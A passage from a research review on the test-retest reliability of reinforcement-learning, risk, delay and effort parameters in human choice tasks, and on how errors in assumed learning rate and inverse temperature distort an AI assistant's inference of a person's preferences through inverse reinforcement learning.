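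Studies with a wider range of tasks give conflicting results. Witte and colleagues compare their findings with those of Anvari and colleagues (2024), who used simple behavioural measures and found no sign of a general tendency to explore. Anvari and colleagues also included tasks about when to stop searching and about learning the odds of gambles from experience. The findings probably differ because consistency across bandits doesn't extend to other kinds of exploration. As Witte and colleagues suggest, a stable way of choosing restaurants might not predict how someone looks for a job. The simple measures are a less likely explanation, since switching rates agreed well across Witte and colleagues' three bandits.

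Jach and colleagues (2024) found shared structure across nine tasks, but value-guided and directed exploration were opposite ends of one factor, so people high in one were low in the other. In Witte and colleagues' data, the two were separate factors with a positive correlation of 0.64. Witte and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the two studies used different models and because their own analysis removed variance specific to each task. If so, the sign of the relationship depends on how researchers analyse the choices.

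A demanding test of a trait is whether one task predicts a different task at a later date. If the loadings were about the same in both sessions, Witte and colleagues' factor implies correlations of only 0.25 to 0.32 between one bandit task in the first session and another six weeks later. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the average squared error in predicting a person's parameter by 9%, compared with assuming that the person is average. Using all three bandit tasks to predict a fourth of the same kind would raise the correlation to about 0.38 and the reduction to about 14%.

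## Stability of risk, delay and effort preferences

Choices in a bandit task depend both on what a person wants and on what they have learned so far. Researchers can remove the learning by telling people what each option offers, for example £10 for certain or a 50% chance of £30. If people's parameters are much more stable in such tasks, the instability in bandit tasks may come from the learning. In two studies already described, the same people did both kinds of task.

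### Gambles with stated odds

Mkrtchian and colleagues' volunteers did a gambling task in the same two sessions as the four-box bandit. On some trials they chose between a sure gain and a 50% chance of a larger one, and on others between nothing and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. They never saw the outcomes. The researchers used 90 choices to find roughly where each person was indifferent between the options, then fitted a model to 120 further choices around that point.

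The model comes from prospect theory, an account of how people decide when they know the odds. A sure amount S is worth S^ρ, and a gamble that wins G or loses L with equal chances is worth

½G^ρ − ½λL^ρ

A ρ below 1 means the person dislikes risk. With ρ = 0.8, an even chance of £30 is worth the same as £12.60 for certain; with ρ = 0.5, only £7.50. The loss aversion parameter λ is the weight on losses relative to gains. At ρ = 0.8, a gamble with even chances of winning £30 or losing £10 is worth accepting if λ = 2 but not if λ = 3. As in the learning models, an inverse temperature β sets how closely choices follow these values.

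The agreement after two weeks, in 49 people, was:

| Parameter | ICC, separate fits | 95% interval | Inside a joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 0.78 | 0.55 to 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Loss aversion | 0.68 | 0.50 to 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Inverse temperature | 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.89 | 0.91 |

By the paper's own labels, risk aversion is "excellent" and loss aversion "good", although its abstract has them the other way round.

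These figures are higher than those for the bandit, though sometimes only slightly. Loss aversion, at 0.68, is close to the punishment learning rate, at 0.63, and in the joint models they are 0.87 and 0.85. The gap is wider for the inverse temperature, whose closest counterparts in the bandit, the reward and punishment sensitivities, had ICCs of 0.52 and 0.45. The inverse temperature describes how consistently people act on their preferences rather than what they prefer, so stating the options explicitly may make most aspects of a person's choices easier to measure.

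The stability of the inverse temperature (β) may come partly from risk aversion, because the risk-aversion parameter (ρ) changes the scale of value. The difference between £20 and £10 is worth 1.3 units at ρ = 0.5 and 4.7 units at ρ = 0.8, so a person with the higher ρ needs a β about 3.6 times lower to choose equally consistently. If ρ is stable, β will tend to look stable too.

The prediction test shows a clearer difference between the tasks. Parameters from the first session gave the choices in the second an average probability of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the offers were meant to be hard to choose between. A person's own parameters also predicted their choices better than the group's average parameters did, which wasn't true in the bandit. The correlations of 0.72 to 0.84 are high enough to imply this, since estimating a person's later parameter from their earlier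 one gives an average squared error 0.32 to 0.56 times that of using the group average.

Mkrtchian and colleagues obtained unusually good results for this kind of task. They cite earlier studies with retest correlations of about 0.25 to 0.61 for loss aversion and 0.50 to 0.60 for risk aversion, and suggest that tailoring the offers to each person may have improved their own results.

### Twelve weeks of lotteries and delays

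Schurr and colleagues' weekly battery included two tasks with nothing to learn. In the lottery task, people made 30 choices between a safe ticket and a risky one. The safe ticket might offer a 20% chance of $2 and an 80% chance of $1.60, while the risky one offered a 20% chance of $3.85 and an 80% chance of 10 cents. In the delay task, they made 27 choices between a smaller amount now and a larger amount later. The model of the delay task assumes that an amount A, available after a delay D, is worth

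A / (1 + kD)

where k is the discount rate. With k = 0.01 per day, $50 in 100 days is worth $25 now.

Over the 12 weeks, risk attitude had an ICC of 0.95 and the discount rate had one of 0.93. The inverse temperatures in these tasks had ICCs of 0.90 and 0.91. The three bandit weights in the same study had ICCs of only 0.49 to 0.62.

People still changed with practice, becoming more willing to take risks and to wait, and choosing less randomly. Risk aversion also fell by 0.58 standard deviations between sessions in Mkrtchian and colleagues' gambling task. Shifts like these, shared across people, lower an ICC only a little.

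The ICC of 0.95 leaves out many of the most cautious people. Schurr and colleagues excluded 32 of the 90 participants from the lottery analysis because they picked the same ticket on more than 80% of trials, and in every case it was the safe one. Such choices show that a person dislikes risk but not how much, and the model wouldn't fit properly with these people included. The ICC comes from the 47 remaining participants who had complete data.

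The fitting method may also exaggerate the difference between the tasks. Schurr and colleagues' nested model pulls each weekly estimate towards the person's average, which raises ICCs most when a week provides little information. The delay task had 27 choices a week, while the bandit had 300. In the earlier example, where measurement error had three times the variance of the real weekly changes, a true ICC of 0.80 became about 0.94. If the error had half the variance of the real changes, the ICC would become about 0.86. The shorter, noisier task would therefore look more stable even if both tasks had the same true ICC.

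This probably can't explain the whole gap. With the larger amount of error, a reported ICC of 0.93 for the discount rate would mean a true ICC of about 0.77. The bandit weights' true ICCs should be no higher than the reported ones, because the same pull can only have raised the reported values.

Some parameters that don't measure preferences were also stable. The go/no-go learning rate had an ICC of 0.90. In a task where people judged whether coloured squares had changed, the detection threshold and the noise in perception both had ICCs of 0.96. Schurr and colleagues note that models with fewer parameters tended to be more stable. The lottery and delay models have only two each, which may partly explain their stability.

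### Delay and effort in other studies

Studies that don't pull a person's sessions together in this way usually find lower retest reliability for delay discounting. Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024) compiled 262 measures of how people discount delayed or uncertain rewards, from 30 publications, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*. *Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers* cites an average retest correlation of 0.67 from a recent meta-analysis and reports a two-week ICC of 0.80 in its own data. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites earlier results of 0.77 over five weeks and 0.71 over a year. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, a phone-based study of 97 people, scores on a standard questionnaire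 correlated at only 0.51 between two phases.

These figures are well above the learning-rate figure of about 0.2 in Schaaf and colleagues' bandit, but they overlap with the 0.60 and 0.63 from the restless bandit. The year-long result is the most impressive, because hardly any learning studies have retested people after that long.

*Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* (Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues, 2023) compared how delay, risk and effort affected the value of a reward for the same 23 students, who took part three times over four weeks. The students imagined being offered 3,000 pesos after a delay of two weeks to three years, with a probability of 90% down to 10%, or for walking for ten minutes to two hours. In each case, the computer adjusted a smaller, easier reward until the student valued the two about equally.

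The intraclass correlations were 0.56 for delay, 0.53 for probability and 0.62 for effort. With so few people, each interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.75, so these results don't reliably show which preference is most stable. In the last two sessions, students who discounted delayed rewards heavily also tended to discount uncertain ones heavily, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.63. The evidence linking effort to either was weak, so a measure of someone's patience may not predict well how much they mind hard work.

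### One hidden value behind ratings and choices

Claire Jaffré and colleagues, in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (November 2026), recruited 72 healthy adults, and 67 remained in the analysis after a second visit four weeks later. The participants read short descriptions of hypothetical everyday rewards (a chocolate cookie), punishments (a scratched phone screen) and efforts (walking up five flights of stairs). They rated each item, chose between two items of the same kind, and accepted or refused trade-offs such as climbing the stairs to get the cookie.

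The model gives each item one hidden value, V, which appears in three equations:

- rating = s(β₁V)
- probability of choosing the left item = s(β₂(V_left − V_right))
- probability of accepting a trade-off = s(β₃(V_benefit − V_cost))

Here s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the two-option choice rule, and costs are positive numbers. If the cookie has a value of 5, the stairs have a cost of 4 and β₃ = 1, the person accepts the trade-off with probability 0.73. The model estimates the cookie's value from these trade-offs together with the cookie's rating and the choices between it and other rewards. In most comparisons, the hidden values were better than the ratings alone at predicting choices left out of the fit.

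As with reward sensitivity, the answers can't determine the overall scale of value, so priors on the values settle it.

In simulations of 1,000 people, the model recovered the average value of each kind of item well, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.91. The correlations for the slopes were 0.91 for β₁, 0.57 for β₃ and 0.04 for β₂, so β₂ was practically not recovered. Choices between two rewards depend only on the difference in their values, so wide differences with a low slope look the same as narrow differences with a high slope. The spread of a person's values was also hard to recover, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.46. The model can therefore estimate how much someone likes rewards on average, but not how strongly they distinguish between them.

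The participants also squeezed a handgrip for nominal rewards of between one cent and €20. The model for this task has weights for reward, the cost of effort and fatigue. The table shows both sets of results:

| Measure | Recovery in simulations | Correlation after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of rewards | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Average value of punishments | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Average value of efforts | 0.89 | 0.53 |
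| Grip: weight on reward | about 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Grip: cost of effort | about 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Grip: fatigue | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.18 |

Measurement error explains only part of the shortfall in the described items. Dividing each retest correlation by the square of its recovery correlation gives a rough stability of 0.85 for rewards, 0.74 for punishments and 0.67 for efforts. People may have found effort more unpleasant on one visit than the other, or the model may misdescribe how they answer. Jaffré and colleagues say they can't tell error from real change because they don't know each person's true state on each visit. Simple summaries of the answers were generally as stable as the model's parameters.

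Parameters from the two tasks were also only weakly correlated across people. The value of described efforts correlated at −0.18 with the cost of effort in the grip task, and the value of described rewards correlated at −0.11 with the weight on reward. Neither correlation was significant. The measures were so unstable that even a perfect underlying relationship would have produced correlations of only about −0.47 for effort and 0.62 for reward. The effort result is compatible with a moderate link, but the reward result is far from the expected value and has the wrong sign.

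Some of the difference may arise because people imagine effort in one task and exert it in the other. People who reported more fatigue on questionnaires also rated the described efforts as more unpleasant (correlation −0.47), but no questionnaire was reliably linked to handgrip behaviour.

### Ways of measuring risk preference disagree

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. Some were tasks, such as choosing lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. Others were questions about how willing people were to take risks, or how often they smoked, drank or gambled.

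The tasks had an average correlation of only 0.08 with one another and 0.06 with the questions about willingness. Those questions correlated at 0.20 among themselves. Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference, but it was based on the self-reports and explained almost none of the variation in the tasks. When 109 people repeated everything six months later, the factor correlated at 0.85 with its earlier value, while the average correlation for the tasks was 0.46.

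Noise in the tasks can't explain such weak agreement. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.46, correcting for the noise raises a correlation of 0.08 between them to only 0.17. Frey and colleagues made a similar correction for each pair of measures, and the gap between tasks and self-reports remained.

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. They estimated a reliability of 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Correlations between different categories of measure were about 0.1 or lower, and differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

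A reliability of 0.25 is far below Schurr and colleagues' 0.95. Giving each person 120 tailored gambles or 12 weekly sessions usually takes too long for a large survey, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than single questions. The high reliabilities in small studies are therefore achievable with careful measurement, but shouldn't be expected from just any question about risk.

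The disagreement extends to tasks that look almost alike. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, cite a comparison of two common lottery tasks whose results correlated at only 0.16 to 0.17. In another study they cite, any two of three methods classified only about 55% of people the same way, as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. One possible cause they discuss is that some tasks may lead people to think about what a gamble is worth and others about beating a competitor. Another is that "risk" may mean recklessness in a questionnaire but only variable winnings in a lottery.

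People can give different answers under different methods without contradicting themselves. *The risk elicitation puzzle* points out that calling them inconsistent assumes that they have a stable preference and that every method measures it. Someone might sensibly gamble a few pounds in a laboratory but refuse to gamble their savings.

Even when people's choices in a task are repeatable, they may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. In Frey and colleagues' data, choices in the tasks had an average correlation of only 0.03 with how often people did risky things in real life, such as smoking or gambling, which reduces the average squared error of a prediction by about 0.1%. For the questions about willingness to take risks, the correlation was 0.13, which reduces the error by just under 2%.

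## Inferring what a person values when the learning parameters are uncertain

In a laboratory task, researchers know the reward from every choice, so they can estimate the person's learning rate (α) and inverse temperature (β). An AI assistant inferring someone's preferences has to estimate the rewards instead. It may see that the person tried a new restaurant and what they ordered, but not how much they enjoyed the meal. To estimate that enjoyment from the person's choices, the assistant has to assume a learning rule, including values for α and β. Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning.

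The assistant can use the same likelihood as before, but it now tries out different rewards instead of different parameters. It gives more weight to the rewards that make the choices likely:

P(rewards | choices) ∝ P(rewards) × P(choices | rewards, α, β)

Suppose every new restaurant starts with a value of 0, and a person's enjoyment of their first visit to one is r. If they then choose between that restaurant and an untried one, the log-odds of going back are αβr. Someone who goes back 71% of the time has log-odds of 0.9. If the assistant assumes that β = 3, it infers that r is 1 when it assumes α = 0.3, but 0.5 when it assumes α = 0.6. An assistant that overestimates how fast people learn will therefore underestimate how much they enjoyed their meals.

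### When the assumed inverse temperature is wrong

Suppose a person already knows two snacks well and picks A over B 75% of the time. The log-odds of picking A are ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. In the model, they equal β times the difference in value between the snacks. Choices between the two can't determine the scale of value, so we measure value in pounds. The difference is then 22p if β is 5 and 44p if β is 2.5.

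The person prefers A in both cases, so a wrong β does no harm if the snacks cost the same. But if A costs 30p more, the assistant should buy B for a person with a β of 5 and A for a person with a β of 2.5.

An assistant can even get the order of preferences wrong when it compares two areas of life. Suppose someone picks their preferred kind of film 80% of the time with a β of 5, and their preferred restaurant 75% of the time with a β of 2.5. The true differences in value are 28p for the film and 44p for the restaurant. An assistant that uses a β of 5 for both will estimate the restaurant difference as 22p and conclude that the film matters more. A mismatch of this size is realistic, since the people in Eckstein and colleagues' study had an average β of about 10 in one task and 3 in another.

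### When the assumed learning rate is wrong

Suppose that a person values one option at 0.8 and another at 0.5. The first option gives no reward twice in a row, and the person then switches to the second. Each unrewarded choice multiplies the first option's estimated value by 1 − α, so the estimate falls to 0.07 if α = 0.7 but only to 0.51 if α = 0.2.

If the person learns fast, two misses are enough to explain the switch. If they learn slowly, the first option is still slightly ahead, so the switch suggests that they like the second option more than the assistant thought, though it could also have been a slip.

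To see how much the assumed α matters, compare two hypotheses. Under one, the second option is worth 0.5, as the assistant believed. Under the other, it is worth 0.9, because the person gets something from it that the assistant had missed. With β = 5, the probabilities of a switch are:

| Assumed learning rate | Second option worth 0.5 | Second option worth 0.9 | Evidence for the extra liking |
|---|---|---|---|
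| α = 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.1 to 1 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 1.8 to 1 |

A single switch is weak evidence under either learning rate. But if the same situation comes up five times and the person switches every time, the evidence grows to about 19 to 1 under α = 0.2 and only 1.6 to 1 under α = 0.7. An assistant that starts at even odds would then give the extra liking a probability of 95% in the first case and 62% in the second. If it assumes slow learning for a person who learns fast, it will mistake a reaction to ordinary bad luck for a preference.

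### Helping a person who is still learning

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied an assistant that observes a person's choices and can override them. In each round, the person asks for one of several options, and the assistant decides which one they get. The person sees the reward, but the assistant sees only the requests. The assistant is trained on simulated people who follow the same learning rule as the person, so it doesn't have to infer that rule.

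Most work on inferring preferences assumes that people already know what they like and make occasional random mistakes. Under that assumption, an assistant can supply whatever the person asks for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this can fail permanently if the person is still learning. Someone who has bad luck with the better option early on stops asking for it, the assistant stops supplying it, and neither ever finds out that it was better.

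They also ran simulations with four options, 50 rounds and five kinds of learner. In one test, the assistant watched five choices and then estimated the options' payoffs. Its estimates scored above 0 if they fitted the true payoffs better than its initial guess did, and below 0 if they fitted worse. In another test, the assistant helped for all 50 rounds. The table compares an assistant that knew the learning rule with one that assumed the person already knew the best option.

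| Simulated learner | Estimate, rule known | Estimate, learning ignored | Extra reward, rule known | Extra reward, learning ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | 0.49 | −0.23 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 | 3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options by their chance of being best | 0.02 | −0.23 | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain options, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 | 2.43 | 1.28 |
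| Near-optimal learner | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For three of the five learners, ignoring learning gave estimates worse than the initial guess. It also made the assistant's help harmful for all but one of them. The exception was the learner that favours uncertain options. Researchers have used its rule to model human choices, so real people might fare better than most of the learners in the table.

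An assistant that knows the person is learning can still do harm if it assumes the wrong learning rule. An assistant trained on the third kind of learner lowered the first kind's reward by 2.18 units. But an assistant trained on the first kind helped all of the first four kinds, with gains between 0.33 and 2.13. All the people were simulated, and they differed in their learning rules rather than in the value of α within one rule.

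### Recovering rewards by watching

Learning can also help an observer infer what a person values, because a learner tries the worse options and gives them up at different speeds, which can indicate how bad each one is. An observer can't get this information from an expert who always picks the best option.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, use this to recover rewards in tasks where actions also change the situation, such as finding a route through a grid. They assume that the learner keeps improving through a particular kind of update and that its choices follow value at a fixed temperature (the inverse of β). An observer that knows the temperature, how the environment works and two successive strategies exactly can recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. The formula multiplies the entire reward by the assumed temperature,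 so a wrong temperature changes the strength of the inferred preferences but not their order, as in the snack example.

In a more realistic test, the observer saw only 1,000 actions after each improvement and assumed a temperature of 0.7 when the true one was 0.3. In three of four cases, it still found a better strategy than the learner's. In one of these, it scored 4.73 after watching a learner that reached 3.59, when the best possible score was 5.68. In the fourth case, the learner used Q-learning, which extends this report's learning equation to sequences of actions. The observer scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, a difference well within the variation between runs. Jacq and colleagues measured how well the observer could act, which depends much less on how strong the preferences are than a trade-off against money does.

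*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) takes another approach, in which the observer directly sees the successive settings of the learner's strategy. This is possible with software but not with a person.

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) assume that the observer of a bandit task knows the learner's exact algorithm and the best option's reward. The observer can then rank the options easily, because a good learner picks better options more often, but estimating their rewards is harder. Guo and colleagues prove that the error for an option can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tried it, so halving the error takes about four times as many tries. If a person gives up on a restaurant after two visits, the assistant has little information about how much they disliked it.

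Choices reveal even less when someone samples at random for a fixed period and then always takes the option with the best average. They show which option that was, but not how much better it was than the others.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, show that what can be inferred about a person's preferences depends heavily on how the person is assumed to learn. They give the example of a film recommender whose user is still finding out that they like thrillers. If the only assumption is that the user's choices get close to the best possible in the long run, the recommender can learn only the user's favourite genre, because a user who watches thrillers every night might hate all other genres or like them all equally.

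The recommender can do better if the user follows the softmax rule with a known β and the user's estimates approach the true values over time. It can then estimate each option's value relative to the average by taking the logarithm of how often the user chose it, subtracting the average logarithm across options and dividing by β. In the snack example, with β = 5, choice rates of 75% and 25% give 0.11 and −0.11, the same difference of 0.22 as before. The guaranteed accuracy gets worse when the user rarely chooses some options.

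In the standard model of human learning, the assumption that estimates approach the true values fails when rewards are random and α is fixed. For an option that wins a pound 80% of the time, an α of 0.3 keeps the estimate moving around 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.17, however long the person plays. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider only rewards that are the same every time and leave random ones to future work.

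Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, estimate the learner's current beliefs about the differences between options, not the true rewards, because without further information, choices reveal only those beliefs. Their method requires knowing how uncertain the learner was at the start and how noisy the rewards are, as well as a good estimate of the probability of each choice, but it doesn't require the exact learning rule.

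That last requirement is hard to meet with a person, who makes each choice once and then learns from it. In one of their simulations, the learner made 500 to 2,000 choices between updates, so the observer could count them. The method also stops working once the learner has settled on a favourite, because different values then produce nearly the same choices. Under the softmax rule with β = 5, a person chooses the better option 98.2% of the time when the difference in value is 0.8, and 99.3% of the time when it is 1.0. An observer would need hundreds of choices to tell these apart.

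### How far a wrong model distorts the rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the assumed model of a person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred rewards. They prove that when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose rewards the assistant would get badly wrong.

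The proof depends on a very contrived example that is unlikely to describe any real person. The person in the example behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that under a narrow range of rewards they would be a billion times more likely to take almost exactly the action that the assistant happened to observe.

Under a smoothness condition, Hong and colleagues prove a more reassuring result:

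expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted choice probabilities are from the real ones. The constant c, which has to hold for both the model and the person, measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the assumed reward moves away from its best value. If an assistant improves its model of a person, this result guarantees that the worst possible error in the rewards also shrinks.

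For the choice between two snacks, c depends on β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the preferred one. If a person with a β of 2.5 picks A 75% of the time, β²p(1 − p) is 1.17. An assistant that assumes a β of 5 has a model error of 0.09, so the bound allows an error of up to about 40 pence in the difference in value between the snacks. The actual error is 22 pence. The bound is looser for stronger preferences. If the person picked A 99% of the time, β²p(1 − p) would be 0.06 and the bound would be too loose to be useful.

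Hong and colleagues simulated people who misjudged how their actions would turn out, who were short-sighted, or who were still learning to land a spacecraft in a video game. Small errors in the model never led to very large errors in the inferred rewards. They also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred location of the landing pad got more accurate as the assumed model came closer to how these people played. But the researchers combined all ten players into one average player, so we can learn little from this result about mistakes caused by differences between people.

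*Human irrationality* (2021) compares an assistant given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with one that always assumes softmax choice with β = 10. The wrong assumption made it much harder to infer the person's values than the irrationality did. In one example, a person who looks only four steps ahead goes for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. The assistant that assumes softmax choice infers that they don't much prefer the better one.

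Some evidence suggests that slightly underestimating β is generally safer than overestimating it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated experts with four values of β, from nearly random to optimal, and tried each of the four as the assumed value. With little data, the method worked best when it assumed that the expert was less consistent than they were. This is probably because a low β gives each choice less weight, so a few slips can't pull the estimate far from the prior. The test used grid worlds, and the result may depend on the prior.

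Many methods avoid the problem by assuming that the temperature is known. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so, calls this a common convention, and warns that a wrong temperature could harm both the inferred rewards and any decisions based on them.

### Why good predictions don't prove that the values are right

Suppose one assistant estimates that β is 5 and that the person values snack A at 22p more than snack B, while another estimates that β is 2.5 and that the difference is 44p. Both predict that the person will pick A 75% of the time. If that is correct, they will predict any number of new choices between these snacks equally well, even though at least one of them is wrong about how much more the person values A.

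*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who drove a simulated car past traffic. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead, while the paper's method lets planning depth vary from moment to moment. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the person's action in episodes not used for fitting.

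| Method | Pedestrian | Highway | Infers a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% | yes |
| Variable planning depth | 64.7% | 71.8% | yes |
| Network trained to copy people's actions | 68.9% | 79.4% | no |

The best predictor doesn't represent what people value, so accurate prediction doesn't require doing so. The new method also predicted actions much better than the standard one, even though the two inferred fairly similar rewards, with average correlations between them of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from a better account of planning. Both sets of rewards could still be wrong, because the methods share many assumptions.

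Kim and colleagues also ran recovery tests on two individual measures, refitting only part of the model. Recovery was good for one measure, how much a person's planning depth changes near a vehicle. True and recovered values correlated at 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.72 to 0.84 for drivers.

The other measure, how much planning depth depends on the situation, did worse. Its correlation was 0.59 for pedestrians. When the researchers simulated people whose planning depth did not depend on the situation, the fit still returned a median of 0.25, compared with the usual 0.43. The measure correlated with anxiety at −0.30 in the real data and −0.24 in these simulations, so the link with anxiety could come entirely from differences in how far ahead people usually plan.

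Even the better measure was unstable for drivers. When Kim and colleagues retrained the model on the same data with a different random starting point, the ranking of drivers correlated at only about 0.2 between runs. The recovery tests gave good results because their simulations kept most of the trained model fixed, which also means they don't check the inferred rewards.

To find out which of the two snack assistants is right, someone has to change the choice so that their predictions differ. If A costs 30p more, the first assistant predicts that the person will pick A 40% of the time and the second predicts 59%. It would take about 43 such choices, on average, for the evidence to favour the right assistant by 20 to 1. This test assumes that people give the price its full weight.

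### Four policies for an assistant

An assistant could reuse a person's stored parameters, use parameters typical of people in general, estimate new ones in each context, or ask the person what they value. The studies above don't compare these policies. The comparison here combines their results with the retest evidence from earlier sections, and its numbers are calculations, not experimental findings.

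Suppose β is typically 4 and about two-thirds of people have a β between 2.4 and 6.6. A person picks A over B 75% of the time, and whatever the assistant knows about their β suggests that it is average. The table shows the range that has a two-in-three chance of containing the true difference in value between A and B.

| What the assistant knows about the person's β | Likely difference in value |
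|---|---|
| Only how it varies in the population | 17p to 45p |
| A score from a different task (correlation 0.3) | 17p to 44p |
| A score from the same task weeks ago (correlation 0.6) | 18p to 41p |
| A calibration session today (reliability 0.75) | 21p to 35p |

Reusing a stored parameter from another task helps very little, and a correlation of 0.3 is near the top of what studies have found between learning tasks. The table also assumes that the assistant pulls the stored score towards the average by the right amount. Without that adjustment, a score with a correlation of 0.3 would be a worse guess than the average. The case for reusing a parameter within the same task is stronger but still modest, since Mkrtchian and colleagues' participants were no more predictable from their own earlier bandit parameters than from the group's average. Reusing learning rates is even riskier, because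 the same person may learn faster where things change more often.

A population prior is a sensible default when the assistant knows nothing else. It should come from people doing something similar, and the assistant should use the whole distribution rather than only its average. If the assistant treats everyone as average and two people care equally about a choice, it will conclude that the one who chooses more carelessly cares less. It will also consistently give too little weight to the preferences of groups that choose more noisily, perhaps because they are tired or find the interface confusing. The grid-world results suggest setting β slightly low when there are few choices to go on, but it is unclear whether that applies to people.

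Estimating the parameters in each context fits the evidence best in principle, because they differ so much between tasks. But ordinary choices reveal β only in combination with the rewards, which are unknown here, so the assistant would need some calibration choices with known stakes, such as small amounts of money. The restless bandit's joint model implied that 15 minutes of play gives a reliability of roughly 0.75, and 15 minutes is a lot to ask of someone who only wants a restaurant recommendation. It's also unclear whether a β measured with money applies to restaurants.

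*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* both leave the joint estimation of rewards and β to future work. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which people train a language model by comparing pairs of its answers. Researchers usually use one fixed β for all the comparisons, but this paper proposes altering it so that judgements more likely to reflect a bias count for less. An assistant might also select the environments in which it observes a person, as the algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with an expert.

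Accounting for uncertainty about α is useful even without calibration. In the example of the five switches, an assistant that gives α = 0.2 and α = 0.7 equal probability finds evidence of 2.4 to 1 for the extra liking, compared with 19 to 1 if it assumes α = 0.2. The evidence is weaker because repeated switching also suggests that the person learns fast. But this protects the assistant only against errors it has allowed for. If the person switches because they get bored easily, and no version of the model includes boredom, the assistant can still be confident and wrong.

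Asking people what they value avoids much of this problem. Directly stated values have often been more stable than learning parameters, though different ways of asking can give different answers. The wording matters when someone is still learning. "Which restaurant do you prefer?" measures the person's current estimate, which two unlucky meals may have lowered. "How good was that meal?" measures the reward more directly, and the assistant can average the answers without knowing α or β.

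Chan and colleagues' simulations give this idea some indirect support. The learner who stays after every win and switches after every loss does fairly poorly alone, but the assistant can tell from each request whether the last choice won. With help, this learner earned only 3.5 units of reward less over 50 rounds than it would have by always picking the best option, close to the best unaided learner's shortfall of 3.2. Real answers would be noisier than these signals, and people would get tired of giving them.

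Comparisons between options are easier to answer than ratings, but people answer them inconsistently too, so β must again be taken into account. Questions about price help set the reward scale. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing which questions to ask when the rewards are underspecified.

An assistant doesn't need to ask about everything. If A costs 5p more than B, A is the right purchase anywhere in the range of 17p to 45p. If A costs 30p more, the right purchase depends on β, which the assistant doesn't know, and it could learn more by asking one question about the price than from the person's stored parameters.
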